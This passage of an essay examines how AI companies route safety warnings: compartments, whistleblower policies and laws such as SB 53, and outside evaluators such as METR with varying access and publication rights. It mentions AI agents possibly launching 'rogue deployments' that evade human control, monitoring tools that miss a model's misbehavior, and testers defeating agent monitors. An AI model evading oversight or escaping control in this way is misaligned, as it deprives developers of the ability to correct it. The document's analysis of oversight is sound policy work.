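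The sanitized report is the easiest option, and it can work even if the colleague never learns the cause. If he knows eight repairs for similar faults, he can send her all of them. At a day per test, she would know in less than two weeks whether any of them worked. But perhaps none of them works on a model that thinks without writing, and he is unlikely to invent a new one if nobody tells him the cause. He may also guess the secret, since an expert on monitoring who hears that a model writes less and reasons better will probably suspect its architecture.

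American intelligence agencies often put a "tear line" in a report and write a version below it that they can share more widely. A company could do the same and have the writer say what kind of detail she removed and whom to ask about it. Otherwise readers may assume a vague warning is minor, as mission control did when it saw the grainy pictures from *Atlantis*.

A cross-cleared reviewer doesn't have to guess, but she can connect the fault with the repair only if she has come across both. She also needs the authority to read the colleague in or order a test of his repair. Otherwise she can only go back to the project head, who has already decided to wait. If project heads influence her pay or promotion, she may learn not to press them.

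The anonymous line hides the researcher's name, but the more detail she gives, the easier she is to identify. If the company has 5,000 staff, a complaint that it tests its models too little could come from almost any of them. Mentioning the new model narrows the field to the 40 people on the project, and quoting the figures narrows it to the perhaps three people who have seen them. Without the figures, though, the compliance team has little to investigate.

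Directors can see that missing 45% of cases is worse than missing 10% without understanding the architecture. But they may still ask the chief executive whether the difference matters, and he may want the release as much as the project head does. The report may also reach them too late. If the board sees such reports once every 13 weeks and the researcher writes at a random point in between, the directors have only a 46% chance of seeing her report before the release in six weeks. Urgent warnings therefore need a way to reach a director the same day.

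A state attorney general is independent of everyone at the company, but the office can't repair a model and may not have staff who understand the figures. It also acts on violations of law. The researcher may have found a violation if the company has publicly promised that its monitoring catches at least 80% of such cases, but without a promise she may only have found a bad decision.

### What developers have published

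OpenAI set up an anonymous "Integrity Line" in April 2024 and published a policy on raising concerns the same year (OpenAI, 2024). It released a revised version on 12 January 2026 (OpenAI, 2026). In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), the AI Whistleblower Initiative called the new version the most comprehensive among frontier AI companies. The initiative campaigns for companies to publish such policies and had sent OpenAI criticisms of the old one.

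The policy bans retaliation against anyone who raises a concern in good faith. Staff may report to an outside authority, including Congress, without telling the company first. The compliance team can exchange messages with an anonymous reporter without learning who she is, so it can ask for the details it needs.

OpenAI handles misconduct and safety concerns differently. People who report misconduct can normally expect an acknowledgement within two business days and an update within 30 days. For a safety concern, the compliance team and relevant experts consider whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. They may conclude that this is already the case, or take the matter to senior leadership, an internal safety group or the board's safety committee. Under the policy, this review has no deadline and is not a formal investigation.

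In the example, the compliance team might close the case after finding that the project head knew the figures and had the authority to decide. But he didn't know about the colleague's repair, which might have made a delay unnecessary or very short. The team would have to ask someone outside the compartment to learn this. The policy limits each report to a few people on "a strict need-to-know basis", which protects the person who made it but also makes it less likely that the right expert will see it. The policy has no procedure for concerns about projects that the reviewers don't have access to.

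The policy also counts the unauthorized use of alternative communication channels as misconduct, which is relevant to OpenAI's complaint about the Signal chats in the 2026 dismissals. In the post announcing the revision, OpenAI (2026) distinguishes raising concerns from revealing trade secrets, which it still forbids except in legally protected disclosures. The two can't be separated when the warning contains the secret, as a warning about Astra's looping would have.

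Other developers have published less. *Call on AI Companies*, a 2025 appeal on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites a Future of Life Institute index that found no published whistleblowing policy at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI or Mistral. Some of them may have published one since. In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets its rules for managing dangerous capabilities, Anthropic had promised staff a way to report breaches of those rules anonymously. It had also said it would not use non-disparagement clauses to stop people from raising safety concerns.

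### Agreements that bar criticism

A non-disparagement clause forbids someone to criticize a company, even if the criticism reveals no secrets. The researcher could break one by saying that her employer releases models too early, though this gives a competitor nothing to copy. Such clauses therefore add little security beyond what a confidentiality agreement already provides.

OpenAI used to ask departing staff to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, recount that Kokotajlo refused in 2024, although he stood to lose nearly $2 million in equity he had already earned. The company backed down after the press reported it. That July, whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, about OpenAI's employment, severance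 and nondisclosure agreements. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*, they said the agreements made workers give up their right to whistleblower rewards and could have penalized those who took concerns to federal regulators.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, published the letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns. Ordinary whistleblower law didn't help much, because it protects people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks they feared came from legal activity. They asked companies to drop non-disparagement agreements over such risks, set up an anonymous way to report concerns to the board, regulators and an independent expert body, and support a culture of open criticism.

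The letter left companies considerable room for secrecy. The signatories agreed that companies could protect their trade secrets, and that staff should first use an adequate anonymous process if one existed. They wanted protection for employees who made confidential information about risks public only after other processes had failed. A company could have accepted nearly all of these terms without relaxing its internal limits on who could see what information.

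A similar clause came to light at Google DeepMind in autumn 2026. On 21 October Sofia Liguori, an engineer in London who had resigned over Google's military work, told the BBC that in principle she could not criticize Google for the rest of her life. The same day Andreas Kirsch, a researcher who had also quit, posted the clause from an agreement he had signed in 2024. He said that the clause made no exception for protected disclosures, and that he had formally raised the issue with the company in September without result. Current staff then checked their own contracts. Dozens joined an internal discussion, and some posted an emoji that read "1984". The Washington Post reviewed a contract and interviewed two current staff members, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*.

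On 30 October a Google executive told staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who leave. On 3 November, according to NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks*, a spokesperson said that Google had recently removed the post-employment restriction from contracts for new hires and had always encouraged open dialogue about safety. Google did not change existing contracts, and staff wanted those amended too, since managers can reverse a promise not to enforce a clause more easily than they can change a signed contract.

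British law already limits the clause. Section 43J of the Employment Rights Act 1996 voids any contract term to the extent that it would prevent a protected disclosure, which can cover dangers to health and safety as well as crimes. But an employee has to know this and feel confident enough to rely on it. One employee told the Post that if Google could not enforce the clause, "the reason is to basically intimidate people".

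### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Act on frontier artificial intelligence models and whistleblower protections*. The law forbids AI developers from punishing certain employees for reporting serious dangers and from using contracts to prevent these reports. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reprints the text.

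The special protections apply to a "covered employee", whom the act defines as someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The colleague who maintains the monitoring tool probably qualifies, but the researcher may not if her job is to design architectures and she found the fault while doing that work. According to a California Assembly analysis, changes to the bill removed contractors from the protections. Employees outside the definition can still use California's general whistleblower law to report violations of the act.

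A covered employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger because of a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the act's transparency rules. The act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident in which a model does something such as escape its developer's control. A weaker monitoring tool makes such an incident more likely, but the researcher would have trouble showing that the danger was specific. The transparency rules require a large developer to follow its own published safety framework and forbid it to make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. If the company's framework promises effective monitoring, the researcher could more easily make the case that the company broke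 these rules.

The act protects reports to the attorney general, a federal authority, the employee's own superiors, or another covered employee who has authority to investigate or correct the problem. The last group could include the colleague. Read literally, the act would bar a company from using a compartment to stop a covered employee from telling him about a sufficiently grave fault. It does not protect social media posts or messages to independent researchers.

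Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also provide an anonymous internal process. They must send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share reports and responses with officers and directors at least quarterly, excluding any director accused in the report. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, praises the internal channel and the requirement to tell staff about their rights but, as her title shows, she finds the protections inadequate overall.

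A company may redact trade secrets from the documents it publishes, but it must describe what it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years. Employees' reports are exempt from California's public records law. The attorney general may pass them to other parts of government, but must first "strongly consider" the risk to trade secrets and security. The act restricts what officials do with trade secrets in these reports, so employees don't have to remove them before reporting.

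An employee who sues has to show that her report contributed to her punishment. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished her even without the report. This matters because motives are hard to establish. Sayidali and colleagues write that OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies.

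### Trade secrets under federal and European law

An older but narrower federal law, 18 U.S.C. 1833(b), has protected some disclosures since 2016. It gives people immunity from liability under federal and state trade-secret law if they disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. They may also include the secret in a court filing made under seal. The immunity covers contractors as well as employees, but it doesn't extend to accessing files illegally.

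If the researcher suspects that her company has misled the public about its monitoring, she could therefore tell her own lawyer the full story, including the architecture. If she thinks only that the company is making a dangerous but legal choice, the immunity doesn't apply. Its text refers to trade-secret law and doesn't mention lawsuits for breach of contract. The immunity also doesn't protect a warning to a colleague, a journalist or an outside safety researcher.

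The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive protects more kinds of people, including former employees, job applicants, contractors, suppliers and shareholders, as OpenAI's policy explains in an appendix for EU countries. It also treats disclosing a trade secret as lawful if the person meets the directive's conditions and reasonably believes the disclosure is necessary to reveal a breach. The EU's AI Act extends the directive to breaches of the act itself. The directive protects people who go public only in limited cases, such as when the authorities have failed to act in time or the public is in imminent danger. Like the American immunity, it covers breaches of law, so a European researcher would still need to connect the fault to some legal duty.

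The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, would close part of this gap. Its definition of an "AI violation" includes a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger, even if no other law forbids it. The bill would protect current and former employees and contractors, whatever their jobs, when they report to regulators, law enforcement, members of Congress or people inside the company who could fix the problem. It would also protect reports of weak security that could let someone steal advanced AI. An employee who won her case could get her job back with double back pay, and no contract could waive these rights.

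The bill protects only a "lawful act", however, and it has no trade-secret immunity of its own. If an employee revealed an architecture to a senator to describe a danger that broke no law, her employer might argue that the disclosure itself was unlawful. She would be safer describing the danger without revealing the architecture.

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025 with support from both parties, and 22 groups have written to the committee responsible for it, according to his office's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. In late September 2026 he tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that the bill was still pending in early November.

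Congress could also weaken existing protections. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that another package would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules, according to one sponsor's office. If the package displaced SB 53's whistleblower provisions before Grassley's bill passed, employees could lose protection for reporting dangers that involve no violation of law.

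### The route for classified information

People who handle classified information have a more developed route for reporting concerns. Under a 1998 law, an employee or contractor of an American intelligence agency can take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, an official who investigates the agency from within. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the complaint seems credible. The head of the agency then has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees of Congress. If the inspector general doesn't find it credible, the employee may contact the committees directly, after giving notice and following instructions on how to do so securely.

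This route has two advantages over anything available to the researcher. The recipients are already allowed to hear the secret, so she wouldn't have to leave it out of her warning. And an urgent concern can be a serious problem or deficiency in an intelligence activity, not only a violation of law, although differences of opinion about policy don't count. The government's classification rules, set out in Executive Order 13526, also forbid officials to classify information to hide lawbreaking or inefficiency or to avoid embarrassment, and they encourage people with access to challenge a classification they think is wrong. No equivalent rule forbids a company to seal off a project to avoid embarrassment.

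This route can still fail if the official who should forward a complaint withholds it. In August 2019 an intelligence officer filed a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine. The inspector general found it credible and urgent, but the acting director of national intelligence withheld it from the congressional intelligence committees after the Justice Department advised that it didn't meet the 1998 law's definition of an urgent concern. The committees received the complaint six weeks after it was filed, following heavy public pressure. The law also contained no ban on retaliation. Later rules added one, but intelligence contractors such as Snowden had no statutory protection until 2018.

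An AI developer could copy the deadlines and the recipients without waiting for Congress to act. It could appoint someone with access to every compartment, require an answer within 14 days, and give staff a secure way to reach a named director if the answer was no. If the project head's release were six weeks away, there would be time for all three steps.

### The right to report and the willingness to listen

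Most of these laws help an employee after her company has punished her. They can deter retaliation, but they can't make a manager want to hear bad news. The researcher could have every protection in SB 53 and still have a project head who listens politely, changes nothing and stops inviting her to meetings. OpenAI's policy counts deliberately isolating someone for raising a concern as retaliation, but isolation would be much harder for her to prove than a dismissal.

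Under the same policy, managers should listen and escalate concerns promptly. Staff who disagree with a decision should pause and reflect on whether it was made with good intent and after meaningful debate. If it was, according to the policy, "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong". That is often true, and it may spare the compliance team some weak complaints. But the project head in the example meant well and had debated the matter with his team, and he still lacked the fact he needed. The Navy's propulsion program instead made managers look for objections when nobody had raised any.

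Employees generally seem to raise concerns within their own organization first. *Call on AI Companies* notes that three-quarters of the people who received SEC whistleblower awards had first raised the matter internally. That figure can't show how often internal reports succeed, because employees whose companies fixed the problem had no reason to go to the SEC. It does suggest that many external whistleblowers had complaints that someone inside the company could have dealt with.

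## Outside evaluators with access to confidential evidence

The researcher with the failing monitoring tool could also take the problem to an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside a developer with access close to that of its staff. An evaluator who had talked to both the researcher and her colleague might realize that his repair was worth trying, and wouldn't depend on the project head for a promotion. The evaluator could also tell the public that the company was about to release a model it monitored badly, without describing the model's design.

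Much of the public evidence on how outside evaluators work with confidential evidence comes from METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face attack. Its access has grown during 2026, as have arguments about what it may publish.

### The four-company pilot

In early 2026 METR studied whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that they plausibly could start a small one, but could not make it very hard to stop. Each company let METR test its most capable internal model and read the model's raw chain of thought. METR then wrote a private report for each company. After each company decided which of its nonpublic facts METR could use, METR wrote the public report without needing anyone's approval.

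METR disclosed the concessions it had made. Companies could withdraw privately until they approved the use of their information, so readers could not have known if a fifth company had joined and left. METR contested few redactions. It dropped some unflattering claims that it could not firmly support and that mattered little to its conclusions, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It explained that its work relies on good relations with them, and one reader commented that METR needs the companies more than they need METR.

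### The Hugging Face inquiry

Two METR employees and Greenblatt, its contractor, visited OpenAI's premises to examine the Hugging Face attack. They planned to spend two days there but spent six, over three visits. According to Reuters, they received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps in the data. If they had kept to the original plan, they would have had to write their report from the incomplete set.

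Reuters does not say whether OpenAI withheld the transcripts or had not collected them. Either way, the investigators had to notice that something was missing. An employee who suspects a gap can often search for the files herself, but an outside evaluator depends on the developer to tell her what exists. She may notice that some transcripts are missing from a series, but not that the developer has a kind of record she has never heard of.

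The investigators also had far more material than they could read. Semafor reports that they found about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. If the average transcript had one million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words, one person would need about 65,000 hours to read them all. Three people with six days on site must have relied on samples, or on software to do most of the reading.

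OpenAI redacted nonpublic information from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) state in the report that, except where noted, the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got, but acknowledged that worry about deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had affected how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

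In the comments on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*, a reader blamed OpenAI for setting very restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The reader wanted a neutral party to have the kind of access the National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash, and thought legislators should consider requiring it after severe incidents. OpenAI could have turned METR away, an option airlines do not have with the safety board. METR had itself argued in July that developers should log incidents systematically and that independent researchers should investigate the most serious ones or at least review the investigation, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

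### Negotiations over publication

In September 2026 Dario Amodei said that embedded evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Days later OpenAI agreed that evaluators should have "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. One of the two people said that by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed.

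Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new firms while the two sides got to know each other. OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. It redacts confidential information, and evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions.

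The companies feared that evaluators would take what they learned to a competitor. One proposal was to bar evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. Another was to have company employees watch the evaluators. Such monitoring could seriously reduce the flow of warnings, because a researcher is unlikely to say that her project head has made a mistake while a company employee is listening. On 14 October METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, publish assessments promptly, and disclose redactions and limits on access. More than 200 researchers had already signed a letter asking for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

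### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic announced its terms on 15 October. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers:

| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First, including SecureBio | Enough for a narrow investigation | Anthropic must approve |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluator may publicly challenge |
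| Third, so far only METR | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier |

SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic has said it may later give SecureBio more access and wider publication rights. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, and talking to Hugging Face.

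Six METR employees have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. Employees therefore no longer have to work out whether they are allowed to talk to METR, which removes one obstacle to sharing information across compartments.

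Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in narrowly defined categories. METR may say publicly what kind of information Anthropic removed and whether it agrees with the redaction, without revealing the information itself. Evaluators must also be independent, so they cannot own shares in the company, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*.

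Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank regulators stationing permanent examiners in the largest banks. METR can tell the public more than American bank examiners can, because they keep most of what they find confidential. But unlike bank regulators, METR can be asked to leave and can't order the company to change what it is doing.

OpenAI's November pilot with four assessors offered less than employee-level access, according to the three researchers the company had dismissed. In October, OpenAI had let a METR employee and a Redwood employee spend three weeks trying to defeat the tools it uses to monitor its own agents. They found a number of new vulnerabilities, according to METR. A METR employee had done the same at Anthropic for three weeks in March and found several.

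These tests are good evidence that outside evaluators can find faults the staff have missed. But the researcher in the example has already found a fault and is having trouble getting word of it to the person who can fix it. An evaluator can help with that only if told about the fault or given access to the records that show it.

### METR's assessment of AI research at Anthropic

On 5 November, METR published its most detailed study of a single developer. It had worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October to find out how much AI was speeding up AI development. If the speedup is large, dangerous capabilities could appear before anyone has prepared for them.

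METR could see Anthropic's test scores for unreleased models, the computing power used for training, records of how efficient its training methods had become, internal analyses, and information on which staff were responsible for which advances. It interviewed about 15 people, within a scope agreed beforehand that left out particularly sensitive topics. In a few cases Anthropic withheld relevant information because it considered it too sensitive, according to extracts from METR's report quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

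METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times. Anthropic's own index of test results had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It estimated, with a lot of uncertainty, that the use of AI accounted for around 80% of the acceleration, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

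Anthropic had already published an estimate of 1.7 times in its technical report on the model Haiku 5.5, and METR's figure was higher because it included newer models that the company had not released. METR also saw the results of informal Slack polls, in which staff who used the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports. METR treated those answers as very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into them and because a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount.

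METR read both the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report, along with other internal data. It said that the public version "overall understates" how much development was accelerating, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. This comparison may have been the most useful result for the public, because readers of the public version, in effect a sanitized report, could not have known that it gave too mild a picture.

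In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. Three months later, Anthropic gave METR much deeper access. So an evaluator can sometimes criticize a developer in public and still get access later, although outsiders don't know what criticism would have led Anthropic to deny METR access.

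### What Anthropic removed, and on which terms

METR sent Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. METR could state its overall conclusions about risk in the public version, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. According to uncutnews' *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, which reprints much of the report in German, METR says the public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement far more than would be ideal.

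The narrow redaction terms that Anthropic had announced three weeks earlier, in October, did not apply to this assessment. Under the agreement for the assessment, Anthropic could redact any nonpublic information, and METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended significantly on them. METR started work two months before the October announcement. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the project "began well before and is separate from" the embedded evaluators, in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

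The November report therefore doesn't show how Anthropic will behave under the October terms. Those terms might have let METR publish more, since records of how efficiently a company trains its models are not obviously customer data, legal advice or architecture. But Anthropic could argue that some of these records reveal its architecture, or it could show METR less if it can't control what METR publishes.

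McCandlish accepted that the redactions make it harder for others to check METR's work. He defended them by saying that the details of what was driving the speedup were commercially sensitive, and that publishing them would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". The second reason is serious, because if METR is right that fast progress is dangerous, explaining how to achieve it could increase the danger. As with OpenAI's looped models, the evidence behind the warning was an algorithmic secret.

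But the same reason would justify withholding nearly everything about a company's research, including facts that embarrass it. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public that month, so its commercial interest in secrecy was unusually strong. Neither point shows that it removed anything improperly. METR printed a table of the kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss, and said that the table or other explanations in the text covered every redaction that mattered to its conclusions.

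Readers still cannot check METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted the analysis. METR saw no evidence of a serious bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. But its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it was not confident in its final view. An economist or engineer elsewhere might know of a bottleneck that METR overlooked, but they can't tell without seeing the analysis.

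Someone else could check the redacted evidence without publishing it. thezvi suggests that Congress should demand the full report, by subpoena if necessary. Anthropic could also show the 100 pages to a second evaluator, unconnected with METR, and let her say only whether she agrees. There is a partial precedent from March, when METR (2026) read the unredacted version of an Anthropic report on sabotage by one of its models and assessed the company's redactions against four criteria. In November, though, METR based its own conclusions on the redacted evidence, so someone else would have to check it.

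### Compartments inside the evaluator

To get this kind of access, METR has had to build compartments of its own. In a February 2026 post, METR describes six levels of confidentiality, from public to siloed within the organization. Information about an unreleased model, including which company made it, is at the most restricted end. Only the researchers evaluating the model can see what it writes, and everyone at METR refers to it by an animal codename such as "playful-panda".

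New staff practise answering awkward questions in mock conversations. The policy warns them about less obvious ways to reveal a secret, such as the name of a meeting on a room's booking screen, or a bet on a public prediction market. They should also avoid confirming that METR lacks access to a model. If they did so whenever it was true, people could infer from a refusal to answer that METR had access.

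Some of this fits Westrum's model of good information flow. METR praises people for handling secrets carefully, encourages them to report possible lapses in a Slack channel, and keeps a log of slips and near-misses, which it reviews afterwards. When employees admit slips, METR has a chance to prevent similar ones.

But the compartments also limit what METR can pass on. Suppose its tester found that OpenAI's monitoring tools miss a certain kind of misbehavior, and Anthropic had already fixed the same weakness in its own tools. METR's staff might be the only people who could know both facts. Under METR's policy, the tester at OpenAI might not know about the fix, and a colleague who did could not simply tell OpenAI. METR shares its methods and test tasks more widely among its staff and eventually publishes much of that work, so it could teach everyone how to look for the weakness without saying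 where it had found one.

METR's caution is understandable, since it holds secrets from several competitors. At the leak rate assumed for the hypothetical laboratory, six evaluators would add at most 0.6 percentage points to one developer's annual risk of a leak. But a thief who broke into METR might get information about several developers. In August METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key for using public models and later probed its public-facing systems. It believes they reached nothing sensitive.

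### What a few visitors can find out

METR takes no payment for its assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Donors committed about $71 million to it in the six months to August 2026, so it doesn't depend on developers for money, but it does depend on them for access, including free use of their models. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone says so. A law that gave evaluators a right of entry would reduce this pressure, but developers would still know more than evaluators about where to look.

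Under Anthropic's October terms, the researcher in the example could give an evaluator her figures but not explain the architecture. If the evaluator had also talked to the colleague, she might put the two in touch or ask why nobody had tried his repair. The evaluator could not order a test of the repair, and she might not understand why it failed. The evaluator could publish her concern before the release, and a project head who had ignored the researcher would then have to answer questions from his superiors.

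All of this depends on the evaluator hearing about the fault, which is unlikely if she has to find it by herself. Suppose five people at a company of 2,500 know about it, and six evaluators interview 300 employees chosen at random, 50 each. The chance that they interview at least one of the five is 47%. If each of the five would mention the fault only half the time, the chance that the evaluators hear about it falls to 27%. But if each of the five had a 50% chance of going to the evaluators without waiting for an interview, the chance would be 97%.

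The calculation treats the five as independent, and they may not be. If all five work for the same project head, the same fear could keep them all quiet. Evaluators also don't choose people at random, and six skilled investigators with access to internal systems could find some faults in the records without talking to anyone. Even so, employees who come forward help much more than extra interviews do. OpenAI's staff have reason to hesitate, since the company dismissed the man who was METR's main technical contact there. An employee who isn't sure whether her company will hold a conversation against her can avoid the evaluators, and they may never learn that she had something to tell them.
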